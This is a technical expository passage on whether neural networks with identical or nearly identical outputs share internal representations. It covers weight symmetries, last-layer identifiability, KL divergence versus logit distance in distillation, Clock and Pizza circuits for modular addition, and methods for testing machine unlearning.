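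Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, so the network returns its input. Applying Q = diag(10, 1) multiplies the first hidden activation by 10 and changes the weights to W₁ = diag(10, 1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 1). For the input (3, 4), the hidden vector changes from (3, 4) to (30, 4), but the output is still (3, 4). For the unit inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarity matrix changes from diag(1, 1) to diag(100, 1). The input (1, 1) was equally similar to both unit inputs, but is now a hundred times more similar to the first than to the second.

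Other choices of Q can create similarities where there were none. If Q sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), the similarity between the two unit inputs rises from 0 to 1.

These pairs of networks still have linearly equivalent hidden layers, because Q is the linear map between them. But linear equivalence can fail when the task does not use all of the input. Suppose a network must return only the first of two numbers. Its hidden layer can hold (x₁, x₂), with an output weight of zero on the second neuron, or it can hold (x₁, 0). The outputs are identical, but no linear map can recover x₂ from (x₁, 0).

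### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues described every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible squared error on a training set, then examined four classes of these solutions. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class | What it minimises besides training error | Is there only one possible similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
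| Least-squares solutions | Size of W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

General solutions give the same outputs on the training data but can differ in input directions that the data never contain. Least-squares solutions ignore those directions, so they all compute the same function on every input. The similarities among a network's hidden representations can still vary, because making W₂W₁ small restricts only the product of the two matrices. Braun and colleagues showed this by choosing weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still placed items correctly in a hierarchy.

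The last two classes limit the factors themselves. In the two-neuron example, the squares of the identity weights sum to 4. Multiplying the first hidden activation by q changes this sum to q² + 1/q² + 2, which is smallest at q = 1 and rises to 102.01 at q = 10. Rotations remain possible because they don't change the sum, but they don't change the similarities either. The two classes generally have different similarity matrices, which coincide when the training inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction.

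This complicates comparisons of hidden layers. In simulations, Braun and colleagues let the weights drift at random within these classes while the outputs stayed correct. They then measured how well one network's hidden layer linearly predicted another's. The score depended mainly on the classes the two networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

### Which kinds of robustness constrain the hidden layer

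If so many hidden layers work equally well, a network might need a particular one for some other reason, such as coping with noise or performing well on new data. Braun and colleagues tested these explanations mathematically. Random noise of variance σ² in the inputs adds

(σ²/2) × size of W₂W₁

to the expected error. This depends only on the product, so changing the weights with Q has no effect on it. Good performance on new data does not constrain the hidden layer either, since the error on any dataset depends only on the outputs. The solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include ones with nearly arbitrary similarities.

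Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in an output weight gets multiplied by the hidden activation it acts on, so large activations magnify it. An error in an incoming weight gets multiplied by the output weights that follow. For P training inputs X, with the noise in each layer scaled appropriately, the expected error is

(size of W₁X + size of W₂ + a constant)/(2P)

Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this expression. In the two-neuron example with the unit inputs as training data, Q = diag(10, 1) raises the part that depends on the weights from 4 to 102.01 without changing the function. Robustness to noise in the weights is therefore evidence about the hidden layer. But a tester who can only set inputs can measure only robustness to input noise, which does not distinguish between these hidden layers.

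The distinction also matters in practice for compression. Stock and Gribonval note that engineers can rescale neurons before quantisation to reduce the range of the weights within a layer, which makes rounding less harmful. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can therefore give different outputs after the same quantisation.

### Nonlinear networks

Linear networks are much simpler than the ones engineers use, so Braun and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Training from small weights produced a similarity matrix that grouped images of the same digit. The researchers then changed the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the network's predicted label for every training image unchanged. The labels therefore do not determine the hidden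 layer. But because the logits could change, the experiment does not show that networks computing exactly the same function can differ this much inside.

A stricter experiment used only changes that preserve the outputs exactly on the training data. The changes were rescaling neurons, adding neurons with output weights of zero, duplicating neurons while halving the output weights of each copy, and changing weights in input directions that never occur in the training data. The last of these can alter the outputs on other inputs. These changes were enough to remove the grouping by digit from the similarity matrix. In networks trained from eight random starts, the effects of noise resembled those in linear networks. Input noise harmed only the networks with changes in unused input directions. Weight noise harmed the rescaled and enlarged networks more than the originals, although duplication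 was less damaging because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, by Theiss, Saxe, Braun and Grant, extends the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It reduces a broad set of weight symmetries to three changes in the hidden activations, which are adding, duplicating and rescaling a feature, where a feature is one neuron's activation across the test inputs. The similarity matrix is the sum of the features' contributions. Some features are essential to the function, and the others are auxiliary, like D's cancelling pair.

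In D, auxiliary features can dominate the inner product between hidden vectors. For the inputs 2 and 3, the hidden vectors are (2, 0, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 2, 2), and their inner product is 10. If we multiply the incoming weights and constants of the last two neurons by 100 and divide their output weights by 100, the network still returns x, but the inner product becomes 40,006, of which only 6 comes from the neurons that compute the output.

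Theiss and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks computing the same function, the range of possible correlations between a network's similarity matrix and a fixed reference matrix grows with the width of the hidden layer, up to a limit. The limit depends on the test inputs and the reference, but not on the function. If there are no more test inputs than input dimensions plus one, as is common with images, the correlation can typically come arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1 for any reference. For 100 test images, this is possible once the hidden layer has 4,949 more neurons than the smallest equivalent network. Two networks with the same outputs could therefore have very different scores, one almost identical to the reference and the other almost opposite to it.

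Researchers trained small networks from random weights on XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training produced six different two-neuron solutions, in two families that solve the task with different functions. The researchers then built larger networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also built networks with different functions and highly correlated similarity matrices.

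As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can remove this freedom. Deleting D's extra pair, for instance, lowers the sum of squared weights without changing the function. Under conditions that all six XOR solutions meet, every minimum-norm network for a given function has the same similarity matrix, whatever its width. Each feature counts in that matrix in proportion to its contribution to the function. Theiss and colleagues caution that the symmetries in their catalogue may not include every way of computing a function, and the analysis does not cover changes that involve several layers.

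### Which conditions do trained networks meet?

Trained networks rarely meet the conditions of the identifiability theorems. Braun and colleagues describe modern networks as inherently non-identifiable because they have far more weights than their tasks require. Even the small digit classifier has 1,024 hidden neurons for 784 pixels, so it fails the first of the four conditions for deep ReLU networks. The theorem therefore can't rule out that other weights compute the same function, though this doesn't prove that such weights exist. Language models are further from the theorems' assumptions because they contain attention heads. A separate group of results concerns only the last layer and uses the probabilities that a model assigns.

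Rolnick and Kording showed that extra symmetries occur in a set of ReLU networks with positive measure, so random weights have a real chance of producing redundancy, even though they almost never make two neurons exact twins. For example, a neuron in a later layer can fail to switch on for any input. The neuron relu(−relu(x) − 1) outputs zero for every x, and still does after any small change to its weights.

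The theorems would be difficult to use in an output-only test even if most networks met their conditions. The conditions for deep ReLU networks apply to both networks, and checking them requires both sets of weights, which a tester could then compare directly. With only outputs, the tester must assume that the other network has no redundant neurons, which the outputs of A and D fail to show. Wiring can differ too. He and colleagues found that a recurrent network and a one-way chain had identical output probabilities at the moment they compared.

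Trained networks that compute the same function may also differ less inside than the negative results allow. Many training methods penalise large weights, and Braun and colleagues cite work suggesting that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours certain low-norm solutions even without a penalty. If training always reached the minimum-norm solution, we could infer much more about the hidden layer from functional equivalence. Neither of the two studies shows that it does, and their proofs don't model how training selects among the available solutions.

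Some researchers expect networks that solve harder tasks to be more alike inside, because fewer networks can solve them. Theiss and colleagues reply that this need not happen if engineers build larger networks for harder tasks, since the extra neurons allow more variation in the hidden layer. Their argument weakens task difficulty as an explanation for similar representations, but it doesn't show how similar trained networks are in practice. On present evidence, knowing that two networks compute exactly the same function justifies claiming that their components match only when there is separate evidence that the networks lack redundancy or that training selected a particular kind of solution.

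We can also conclude little from the theorems about networks whose outputs are close but not identical. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that any architecture with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer allows a sequence of networks whose outputs approach zero uniformly while their weights grow without limit. The weights still grow if each network is replaced by another that computes the same function. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero, so two networks can be arbitrarily close in their outputs and still arbitrarily far apart in their weights.

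## If their outputs are only nearly the same, how similar are their representations?

Two separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal outputs, even when they learned from the same data. Networks with close outputs can have very different weights, but their representations might still have to be similar. Mathematicians can determine whether they do for the last hidden layer of a large family of models that includes language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The answer depends on how the tester measures closeness.

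### Equal probabilities and the last layer

A model in this family turns an input x into a vector f(x), its embedding, which is the representation in the last hidden layer. The model also has a vector g(y) for each possible output y, called the unembedding. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The logit of y is the inner product f(x)·g(y), and the standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

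p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(z)) over all outputs z)

Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels in place of tokens.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, gave a short proof that two such models with equal probabilities have linearly equivalent last layers, provided that their outputs are varied enough. If we divide the probability of output a by that of output b, the denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm gives

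log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

If a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, assigns the same probabilities, then for every a and b

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b))

Suppose the embeddings have m entries. Choose m pairs of outputs, and make the differences g(a) − g(b) the columns of a matrix L and the differences g′(a) − g′(b) the columns of L′. The m equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

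f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x)

The matrix in front of f′(x) doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map turns the second model's embedding of each input into the first model's.

The requirement that suitable pairs exist is called the diversity condition. Producing m independent differences takes at least m + 1 outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 entries in its embedding, so it has more than enough outputs. A classifier with ten classes and 512 entries in its last layer has at most nine independent differences, so the theorem does not apply to it. The condition also excludes networks like the earlier one, which stored a second number in its hidden layer and never used it. *All or None* (2024) drops both the diversity condition and the assumption that the two embeddings have the same size, but it proves a looser relationship than linear equivalence.

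Even when the theorem applies, the last layer can vary as much as the matrix Q allowed the hidden layer of a linear network to vary. The theorem also doesn't restrict the earlier layers, since f can be a network of any depth and architecture. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much closer to being linearly related than three earlier layers were. This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it, because the theorem requires the models to assign equal probabilities, and models of different sizes don't.

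### Nearly equal probabilities, unrelated embeddings

The usual measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = sum of p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)) over all outputs y

The KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. It weights each output by its probability under p, so differences in the probabilities of unlikely outputs add little. Distillation usually minimises the KL divergence between the large network (the "teacher") and the small one (the "student"). Engineers might hope that a student with a very low divergence has also acquired the teacher's representation.

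Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved by construction that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when their embeddings are far from linearly related. A version with four outputs and two-dimensional embeddings is simple enough to check by hand. The first model places the unembeddings of a, b, c and d on a circle of radius ρ, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The second model swaps the positions of b and c. In both models, the embedding of an input has length 1 and points towards the unembedding of the correct output.

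No linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's. The embeddings of "a" and "c" inputs point in opposite directions in the first model but are at right angles in the second, and a linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors.

For an input whose correct output is a, the logits are:

| Output | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| a | ρ | ρ |
| b | 0 | −ρ |
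| c | −ρ | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 |

Both models give the same winner the same probability. They differ only in whether b or c is less likely. At ρ = 3, the winner's probability is 91% and the KL divergence is 0.13. At ρ = 10, they are 99.99% and 0.00045. The other three kinds of input give the same figures. Increasing ρ lengthens the unembeddings but doesn't change the embeddings, so the divergence can approach zero while the embeddings remain just as different.

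In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured the similarity of the representations with the mean canonical correlation (mean CCA), which is 1 when the representations are linearly equivalent and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

They also looked for the same rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each network a last layer with two entries to make the embeddings easy to plot. The photographs of each class formed a cluster, and some clusters changed places when the network was retrained from a new random start. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks performed about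 equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was only 0.55.

This pair is weaker evidence than the theorem, because its KL divergence was about 1.1, which is not close to zero. It shows that networks can perform equally well with dissimilar embeddings, but not that trained networks can have dissimilar embeddings when their probabilities are nearly equal. Two entries are also very few for ten classes, and a wider layer would leave room for more classes to be neighbours.

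Other experiments suggest that larger networks have less of this problem. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons to classify points on a plane, and the wider ones had more similar embeddings. Roeder and colleagues had earlier trained networks to match the top half of a photograph to its bottom half, and linear similarity rose with more training, more data, and wider hidden layers (from 64 to 8,192 neurons).

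### Measuring the distance between logits

If unlikely outputs carry much of the information about the embedding, a measure that counts every output equally should do better. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) studied one such measure, the squared logit distance. Adding the same number to all of a model's logits does not change its probabilities, so they first shift the logits for each input to have a mean of zero. They then sum the squared differences between the two models' logits and average over inputs.

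Suppose that one model assigns three outputs the probabilities (0.99, 0.009, 0.001) and another assigns them (0.99, 0.001, 0.009). The KL divergence is

0.009·log 9 − 0.001·log 9 ≈ 0.018

The logits differ by 0, log 9 and −log 9, so the logit distance is √2·log 9, or about 3.1. If we make the two small probabilities a hundred times smaller in both models and give the remainder to the first output, the KL divergence falls to about 0.00018. The logit distance stays at about 3.1, because the second output is still nine times as likely as the third in one model and a ninth as likely in the other.

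Unlike KL divergence, the logit distance leads to a useful guarantee about the last layer:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − (squared logit distance)/(m·μ)

Here μ is the variance across inputs of the first model's logits along their m-th most variable direction, which is the least variable one that the embedding can produce. The guarantee is therefore weak for a model that hardly uses part of its embedding.

In the four-output example, with the four kinds of input equally common, the squared logit distance is 2ρ² and μ is ρ². The formula's lower bound on mean CCA is therefore 1 − 2ρ²/(2ρ²) = 0, which guarantees nothing, and the actual mean CCA is 0.5. If the logit distance were a tenth as large, the bound would be 0.99. Making ρ larger doesn't improve the bound, because the squared distance and μ grow in proportion.

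Nielsen and colleagues also tried to rescue the KL divergence. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, and τ is below 1/3, then

squared logit distance ≤ (4·(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

In the second version of the three-output example, τ is 0.00001. The formula limits the squared logit distance to about 9,300, but the true value is 9.7. The factor of 1/τ makes the bound nearly useless for language models. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, and even at that value the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 to guarantee a squared logit distance under 1. Real models give most tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000. A better proof would not help much, because some pairs of distributions require the factor of 1/τ.

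### What students learn from a teacher

The difference between the two measures could matter for distillation, so Nielsen and colleagues trained one group of students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, a second to minimise the squared differences between the logits, and a third to minimise the absolute differences. The tasks were a synthetic one with points on spirals, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), and SUB (computer-generated pictures of 33 bird species).

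The "map error" in the table is a stricter score than mean CCA. Mean CCA uses the best linear map between two sets of embeddings, whether or not that map is consistent with the unembeddings. Map error uses the map that the identifiability theorem prescribes, calculated from many different choices of outputs, and averages the squared error. It is zero only if the two models' probabilities are equal. Its size depends on the scale of the embeddings, so it is comparable only within a task.

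| Task | Student trained on | Label accuracy | Mean CCA | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 | 49.5 |
| Spirals | Absolute logit differences | 99.9% | 0.999 | 1.44 |
| Spirals | Squared logit differences | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | 49.2% | 0.77 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit differences | 49.3% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
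| Birds | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| Birds | Absolute logit differences | 92% | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| Birds | Squared logit differences | 92% | 0.99 | 1.6 |

These differences do not show up in label accuracy. On the birds, the KL students were slightly more accurate than their teachers, which scored 91%, and than the other students.

The bird pictures also made it possible to test whether the students kept information about something other than species. Each picture has one altered attribute, such as the colour of the crest, with 33 possibilities. The teachers learned to represent this attribute as well as the species, and a linear classifier could identify it from their embeddings with 92% accuracy. Accuracy was 75% for students trained on absolute logit differences and 72% for those trained on squared differences. It was only 6% for the KL students, even though they had matched the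 teacher's answers about species, and guessing would score 3%.

An experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues varied the number of entries in the embedding suggests why. KL students matched the teacher's species accuracy with only three entries, while students trained on logits needed at least six. Apparently, identifying the species requires only a small part of the embedding, and the rest mainly affects the relative probabilities of species that the teacher rates as unlikely. KL training penalizes errors in those probabilities only slightly.

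The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the measure from that of successful training. On the spirals and the birds, the students trained to match logits ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the KL students were further from their teachers by both measures. Nielsen and colleagues report no such reversal for CIFAR-100, so that comparison is fairer, and its gap in mean CCA was smaller. None of the experiments used language models. Matching logits can also be a mistake if a teacher's probabilities for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, because the student learns that noise.

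The theorems show that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar embeddings, but not that trained networks with a small divergence usually have dissimilar ones. Nielsen and colleagues cite work that found linear similarity between networks trained with the standard loss, which is closely related to KL divergence. Something else, perhaps the early stages of training, may favour similar embeddings, but a tester who sees only outputs cannot assume that it did.

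### How much of the output the tester can see

These results matter for the tests of served models described earlier, because most of them used only the text of the replies. Suppose a tester knows both models' probabilities in the three-output example and wants to know which model is answering. Each sampled token increases the log odds in favour of the right model by the KL divergence on average. The tester needs about 170 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the first version of the example and about 17,000 in the second, although the logit distance is the same in both. If the interface always returns the most likely token, both models give the same answer every time, so the tester can't tell them apart however many replies they collect.

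Some interfaces also return logarithms of token probabilities, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used to detect very small changes. A complete list is as good as the logits here, since subtracting its mean gives the shifted logits exactly. A list of only the few most likely tokens is much less useful, because it omits the unlikely tokens, which can account for most of the logit distance, and because the tokens on it change from prompt to prompt. The proof of linear equivalence requires the same m + 1 tokens for every input, which would be at least 769 tokens for the smallest GPT-2.

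With complete logits, a tester can learn about the last layer without any access to the network. Put the shifted logits for many prompts into a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. Each row is a linear function of an embedding with m entries, so however many tokens there are, the table has at most m independent columns. If the model meets the diversity condition and the prompts are varied enough, it has exactly m, and counting them reveals the size of the last layer. In the four-output example, the first model's rows are

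(ρ, 0, −ρ, 0), (0, ρ, 0, −ρ), (−ρ, 0, ρ, 0), (0, −ρ, 0, ρ)

The third and fourth columns are the first and second with their signs reversed. Only two columns are independent, which matches the two entries in the embedding. Any two independent columns give the embedding of each input up to an invertible linear map. The tester can recover the reference's embeddings in the same way and compute the mean CCA between the two networks' last layers from outputs alone.

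In practice, rounding and small variations between runs make the count less certain, because columns that should be exactly dependent look slightly independent. The method also applies only to the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues call the identifiability of intermediate layers an open problem, and the tester has no comparable way to reconstruct those layers from complete logits.

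## Do trained networks that behave alike differ inside?

Mathematicians built most of the mismatched networks described so far by hand, to show that they could exist. Ordinary training might rarely produce such pairs, so researchers have checked by comparing the internals of trained networks that give the same answers or nearly the same probabilities.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The task has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so a tester could check them all. One network was a standard transformer, in which the input determines how much information each attention head takes from each position. The other had constant attention, which always gave both numbers equal weight.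 Both networks reached 100% accuracy.

Each network turns every number into a vector, its embedding, and training arranged these vectors in several circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. At k = 1, the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock, and at other frequencies their order is different. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition in which such circles appeared.

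There are at least two ways to add with a circle. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier network, adds the angles:

1. Place a at (cos wa, sin wa), and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply the coordinates to get the position of the sum: cos w(a+b) = cos wa·cos wb − sin wa·sin wb, and sin w(a+b) = sin wa·cos wb + cos wa·sin wb.
3. Compare this position with that of every possible answer c. The logit of c is cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

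Step 2 multiplies activations by one another. Attention can do this, but a relu layer has no direct way to. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two relu neurons can compute:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which is cos(w(a−b)/2)·(cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.
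4. Compare the result with every possible answer. The logit of c is roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos w(a+b−c).

A clock face shows why this works. The numbers 10 and 3, which add up to 1 on a clock, sit at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint lies in the direction 15°. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, but their midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. Doubling the two midpoint angles gives 30° and 390°, which are both the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the regions for different answers look like slices of a pizza.

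The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock, although the sums are different. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but for numbers 29 apart on the circle with k = 1, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| shrinks to about 0.03. A network can get around this by using several circles, because different pairs are nearly opposite on each. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4% and the standard network's was 100%.

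### How to tell a Clock from a Pizza

According to the formulas, the Clock's logit for the correct answer is the same for every question, while the Pizza's depends on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with a score called distance irrelevance. They took the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low score means that the difference accounts for most of the logit's variation. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard network 0.85.

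A tester who saw only the networks' answers could not find this difference, even by asking all 3,481 questions. With the complete logits, the tester could compute the score without looking inside the networks. However, the score of 0.17 was evidence about the algorithm only because the researchers had already worked out the logits that each algorithm should produce.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also used evidence from inside the networks, comparing the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. Each gradient lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of the embedding changes. A Pizza network starts by averaging the two embeddings, so its two gradients are equal. In a Clock network, the gradient for a's embedding is (cos w(c−b), sin w(c−b)), and the gradient for b's embedding is (cos w(c−a), sin w(c−a)). The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99%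 in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. An ideal Clock would average 0% over all questions, so the standard network did not fit the Clock description perfectly either.

Removing all but one circle made the constant-attention network's accuracy fall to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which would look like a reasonably good fit to someone who had not considered the Pizza formula.

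Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to become Pizzas, and the others tended to become Clocks. The boundary was fairly sharp and also depended on the network's width. Some networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left their algorithms for later study.

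### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They based this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

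A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the networks use an approximate version. A neuron becomes active when the answer falls within a certain arc on a circle of a given frequency. Each arc contains many numbers, but each frequency orders them differently, so arcs from several circles have few numbers in common. The network adds up the evidence from all its circles and outputs the number with the most support. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found the same growth in trained networks.

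McCracken and colleagues tested this description by fitting the sum of a cosine in a and a cosine in b to each first-layer neuron. The fit was close in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks without attention. Across many training settings, they could replace the neurons with their fitted functions without lowering the network's accuracy. They accept that the circuits can differ in detail, just as programmers can implement the same search procedure with different data structures.

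A later paper from an overlapping team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes most of the difference in detail too. The researchers downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the relu inputs of neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc expected from the Pizza algorithm. The researchers found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally.

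That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. In standard transformers, some neurons also contained a wave in a+b, which the Clock computes. Gradient similarity still separated the two designs fairly well on average, although it could not classify every network. The two designs seem to be closely related but not identical.

The same study included a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its first layer used four directions (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb), while the Pizza's disc uses only two (cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb). The layers are not linearly equivalent, for the same reason as in networks A and D. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still place the disc in the same family because it is a projection of the four-dimensional shape.

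Even two networks of the same design may have no matching components. Suppose one uses the frequencies 3, 17 and 20 and another uses 5, 11 and 21. Over all 59 numbers, waves of different frequencies have zero correlation, so no linear map can predict any part of one network's circles from the other's. The networks would score zero on a test of linear similarity between their embeddings, even though they run the same abstract algorithm and give the same answers. Whether they match inside therefore depends on whether matching means running the same algorithm or having the same components.

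### A model that relearns too quickly

Modular addition is a tiny task, and the difference between Clocks and Pizzas was visible in the logits. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison by training language models until even their output probabilities were nearly the same. They were studying machine unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. A natural goal is to match a model that never acquired the capability, often called an oracle.

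They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the oracle, with the same architecture on only the English. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text by minimising the KL divergence. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. The divergence approached zero for both, so each student's predictions on Korean text were nearly the same as those of the oracle, which had not been trained on Korean.

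Next, the researchers trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, using about eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text the bilingual model had originally seen. They repeated the training at ten learning rates (the size of each change to the weights) and measured performance every five steps. The student that started from the bilingual model improved quickly. The randomly initialised student improved much more slowly, and its learning curve closely followed the oracle's. The order was the same at every learning rate. A second experiment gave the same result with a model of 300 million parameters and an oracle that had never learned multiplication or division.

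How fast a network relearns depends on its weights as well as its current function. A network with one input and two weights shows that this speed can vary even when nothing is stored. Let y = w₂w₁x. If the output is too high by e, one small training step at learning rate η changes the product w₂w₁ by about

−η·e·x·(w₁² + w₂²)

With both weights equal to 1, the bracket is 2. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the function is the same but the bracket is 100.01, so the network learns about fifty times as fast, even though it contains no more information about the task. Fast relearning therefore proves that the weights differ in some way that affects learning, but not that a particular component still encodes Korean.

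In this example, lowering the learning rate by a factor of fifty would remove the advantage, so the search over ten learning rates makes rescaling alone a less likely explanation. Another experiment suggests that traces of the old training remain. Lee and colleagues suppressed a capability by ordinary unlearning, then damaged the weights by shrinking them and adding random noise. They repaired the damaged model by training it to match the suppressed model's outputs. The more they had damaged the weights, the more slowly the model relearned the capability. This is consistent with the old weights having held something useful for Korean, though the experiment doesn't show where.

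Equal relearning speeds are even weaker evidence that two networks match internally. The randomly initialised student learned Korean about as fast as the oracle, but nobody compared their layers. Two networks can have equally little that helps them learn Korean and still represent English differently.

The experiment also leaves open whether a better output test could have told the students apart. KL divergence can be near zero even when the logits of unlikely tokens differ greatly, and the student that began as a bilingual model may have kept some of these differences. Lee and colleagues did not report the distance between logits.

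### Checking for forgotten facts without an oracle

Developers who want to remove a capability usually have no oracle, because making one would require retraining the model on filtered data. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied how well developers can manage without one. They taught invented facts to nine open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, in five runs each. To check every verdict, they also trained a reference for each run on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. They tested 820 attempts at unlearning.

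One common standard requires a model to be close to the reference on the phrasings used in training. Models that met this standard still recognised the facts in new wording. Their loss on these facts was 2.82 nats lower than on facts that no model had seen, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. This failure is easier to fix than the one in the Korean experiment, because the outputs did differ and the test had only used the wrong prompts.

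A better test compares the supposedly forgotten facts with invented facts that the model never saw, using new wording for both. In 45 runs, it rejected the model that still knew the facts every time and accepted the reference 44 times. But it can only show that forgetting was inadequate. To see whether a model that still knew the facts could pass the output tests, Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from its logits for the answers. The altered model passed the full set of output tests in 12 of the 45 runs, although everything before its logits was unchanged. They note that detecting it would require a relearning test or access to the weights.

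Tests without a reference can also fail when a model can infer the forgotten facts from the remaining data. On the public TOFU benchmark, a reference retrained without the facts had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on them, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar facts. No genuine attempt at forgetting could reach 8, so the test rejected every candidate. Yang and Yeung proved that, under certain assumptions, a tester without the reference can reliably choose an adequate candidate only if the reference's loss can be worked out from what the tester observes.

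Comparing a model with a reference also has limits, because retraining never gives exactly the same model twice. When Yang and Yeung retrained references from scratch, 90% of the shifts in loss on individual facts were at most about 0.9 nats in a typical model family. A test that required a closer match than that would reject a retrained copy of the reference itself.

### The same picture from different parts

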